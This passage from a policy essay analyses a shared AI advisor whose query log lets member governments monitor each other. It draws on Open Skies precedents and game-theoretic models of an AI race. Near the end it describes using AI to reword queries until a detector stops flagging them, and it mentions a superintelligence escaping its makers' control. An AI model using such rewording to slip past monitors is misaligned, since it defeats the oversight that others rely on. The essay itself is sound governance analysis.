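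A joint technical team could instead receive the answer for all the members, including the asker, and help each of them make repairs. This would be fairer, but every engineer's home government would badly want to know the details. News of the embargo could also cause trouble by itself. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings about encryption unsettled markets before the companies and American officials coordinated their statements.

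A government that avoided asking the shared advisor would not alert its rivals to a weakness, but it could not assume that they would remain ignorant, because two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months.

### Members with a better system at home

According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity. If it joined a shared advisor, it could put its most sensitive questions to American systems and still read the other members' queries. This would resemble its position under Open Skies, when it already had excellent satellites. Smaller members would gain a powerful advisor that they could not build themselves, but they would learn least from the query log about the United States, the member they had most reason to watch.

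Open Skies dealt with inequality through quotas under which no state could make more flights than it was willing to accept. An equivalent rule might let a member read the query log only in proportion to its own use of the advisor. A government could easily get around this by having its civil servants ask thousands of trivial questions. Counting only important questions would require someone to decide which ones were important.

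Forethought suggests a stronger measure, under which members would stop training leading models outside the joint project and would need its approval to exceed an agreed amount of computing. This would gradually make their private systems less competitive. The country in the lead would give up the most, so the plan offers the United States a majority of the votes. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The plan's list of major decisions does not include exemptions from a query log, so unless the members added them, the United States could decide alone which queries to hide.

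An American government might still accept such an arrangement in return for money, skilled staff and secure chip supplies, all of which Forethought counts among the benefits. It might also withdraw later, as the United States did from Open Skies against its allies' wishes.

### Readers outside the group

Russia and the remaining Open Skies parties disagreed over passing images to the United States. Members sharing an AI advisor could have a similar dispute over the query log if one of them had a close ally outside the group. A query would be even easier to pass on than a photograph, because an analyst can summarise it in a sentence.

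The members could require people to read the log in secure rooms and could record who opened each entry, so that they would at least know whom to question after a leak. These precautions would also slow the search for hidden projects, and they would burden small governments with few cleared analysts the most. They would not stop a minister who had read a summary from telling an ally what it said.

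Letting the ally join would remove that dispute, but each new member adds more readers and another set of computers that a spy could break into. Forethought expects that more participants could make information security harder, even among friendly democracies. A log of every member's worries would be a very attractive target, and a successful thief would get years of questions at once. The Vienna Document exchanges were less dangerous to lose because they were mostly lists of units and weapons.

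### Arguments over exemptions

Few governments would agree to show rivals their questions about an attack in progress, the protection of their leaders or the location of their nuclear submarines. The members would therefore have to allow exemptions and would then argue about them, as states did over snap exercises and the flight Russia refused during Tsentr 2019.

A fixed number of exemptions would be easier to check than a list of acceptable reasons. Suppose each member could seal five questions a year. If the hidden project used all five, 45 questions would still appear in the log, and the chance of detection would fall only from 92% to 90%. This calculation assumes that all questions are equally revealing, but a competent cheat would seal the five most revealing ones. The log could still record when a member used an exemption and how much computing the answer took, and members could open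 sealed questions after five years.

If exemptions were strictly limited, a government under attack might use up its exemptions in an hour and then have to choose between showing its queries to all members and going without advice. Members could vote to give it more, but an enemy among them might vote no.

Members would also need a way to settle disputes without the accused member's consent. An independent panel could avoid a deadlock like the one the Open Skies parties reached over Kaliningrad, if governments accepted its rulings. Daley recommends that experts from the countries concerned test monitoring systems together before negotiating positions harden, and publish how often those systems fail. For a query log, the experts could plant questions about mock projects among ordinary ones and see how many of the projects analysts found. Such tests would replace the invented 5% with a measured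 figure, but they would also teach the participants how to avoid detection.

### Leaving with the answers

When Russia left Open Skies, its neighbours could no longer fly over its territory, but no country had to return the photographs it already had. A member leaving a shared advisor would likewise keep everything it had learned, including other governments' questions. It could promise to delete its copy of the query log, but the other members could not verify that it had done so.

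Requiring six months' notice of withdrawal, as Open Skies did, would still be useful if the departing member had to keep its questions visible until it left. The other members could look for a sudden rush of questions on one subject and prepare for the departure. They could also suspend the member's access on the day it gave notice, so that it could not collect a last batch of answers. But a government thinking of leaving would then have good reason to stockpile answers before announcing its decision.

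The greatest danger would be a member leaving and taking the advisor with it. Forethought therefore wants to divide the encrypted model among the founders and give the leaders of each founding member a switch that can shut down the data centres. The switches might deter the United States from seizing the half of the system on its territory, but they would also let any founder cut off a service that the others' hospitals and armies might by then depend on. The Open Skies negotiators did not have to consider this problem in 1992, because a state could not ground everyone else's aircraft by grounding its own.

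### Where the military comparison fails

Because all members can use an answer at once, the rule could discourage them from seeking secret advantages in a way that Open Skies never did. A member that used the advisor to design a better missile would also give the design to its rivals, so it would have little reason to ask unless it could build the missile faster than they could. The rule would therefore restrain members with few factories and laboratories the most, while the strongest industrial power could benefit from other members' questions as well as its own.

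AI would also let members check the log faster. Open Skies analysts could spend weeks on a set of photographs, but an AI system could compare each new question with every earlier one as it arrived. Suppose this doubled the chance of recognising a question's purpose from 5% to 10%. A cheating member that moved 40 of its 50 questions elsewhere would then face a 65% chance of detection from the remaining 10, just above the required 61%.

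A cheating government could also use AI to reword its questions until its own detector no longer flagged them. Open Skies hosts could test their camouflage in a similar way, but they had to wait for the next flight to try again. A government with a private AI system could test a thousand versions of a question in an afternoon and put only the safest on the log. Daley adds that states must consider what rivals could later infer from stored data with better systems. A question that looks harmless in 2027 might reveal a great deal in 2035, when the government that asked it can no longer withdraw it.

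The most serious difference is that a lead in AI might last. Ukraine had weeks of warning in 2022 and used some of them to prepare. But if a country gained a lead in AI that let it improve its systems faster than anyone else, its rivals might never catch up, however soon they found out. Daley makes the same point about training runs, describing the discovery of a forbidden run as "information, not a warning" if the state has already trained and copied the model.

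Katzke and Futerman think even this situation could favour restraint. They argue that a race to superintelligence would risk war, a system that nobody could control and the end of democracy in the winning country, so every state would prefer to hold back if it expected its rivals to do the same. With numbers adapted from their example, two states each get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better whenever p is above one in nine. With payoffs like these, a visible log could help a great deal, because governments would need only modest reassurance that their rivals would hold back.

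If the other numbers stay the same but racing alone is worth 20, because the winner dominates everyone else permanently, then racing is better whatever the rival does. Evidence that the rival is holding back makes racing more tempting. Katzke and Futerman would reply that the second set of numbers leaves out the dangers to the winner. They think a lead could be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast, which is also when its makers would be most likely to lose control of it.

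The value of the log therefore depends partly on what governments believe about AI. A government that fears losing control of a superintelligence has a reason to show its rivals that it is not building one, but one that expects to win safely and permanently has a reason to keep its important questions off the log. The second government would be hard to stop, because in Coe and Vaynman's model a large enough gain can make cheating worthwhile even when detection is certain.
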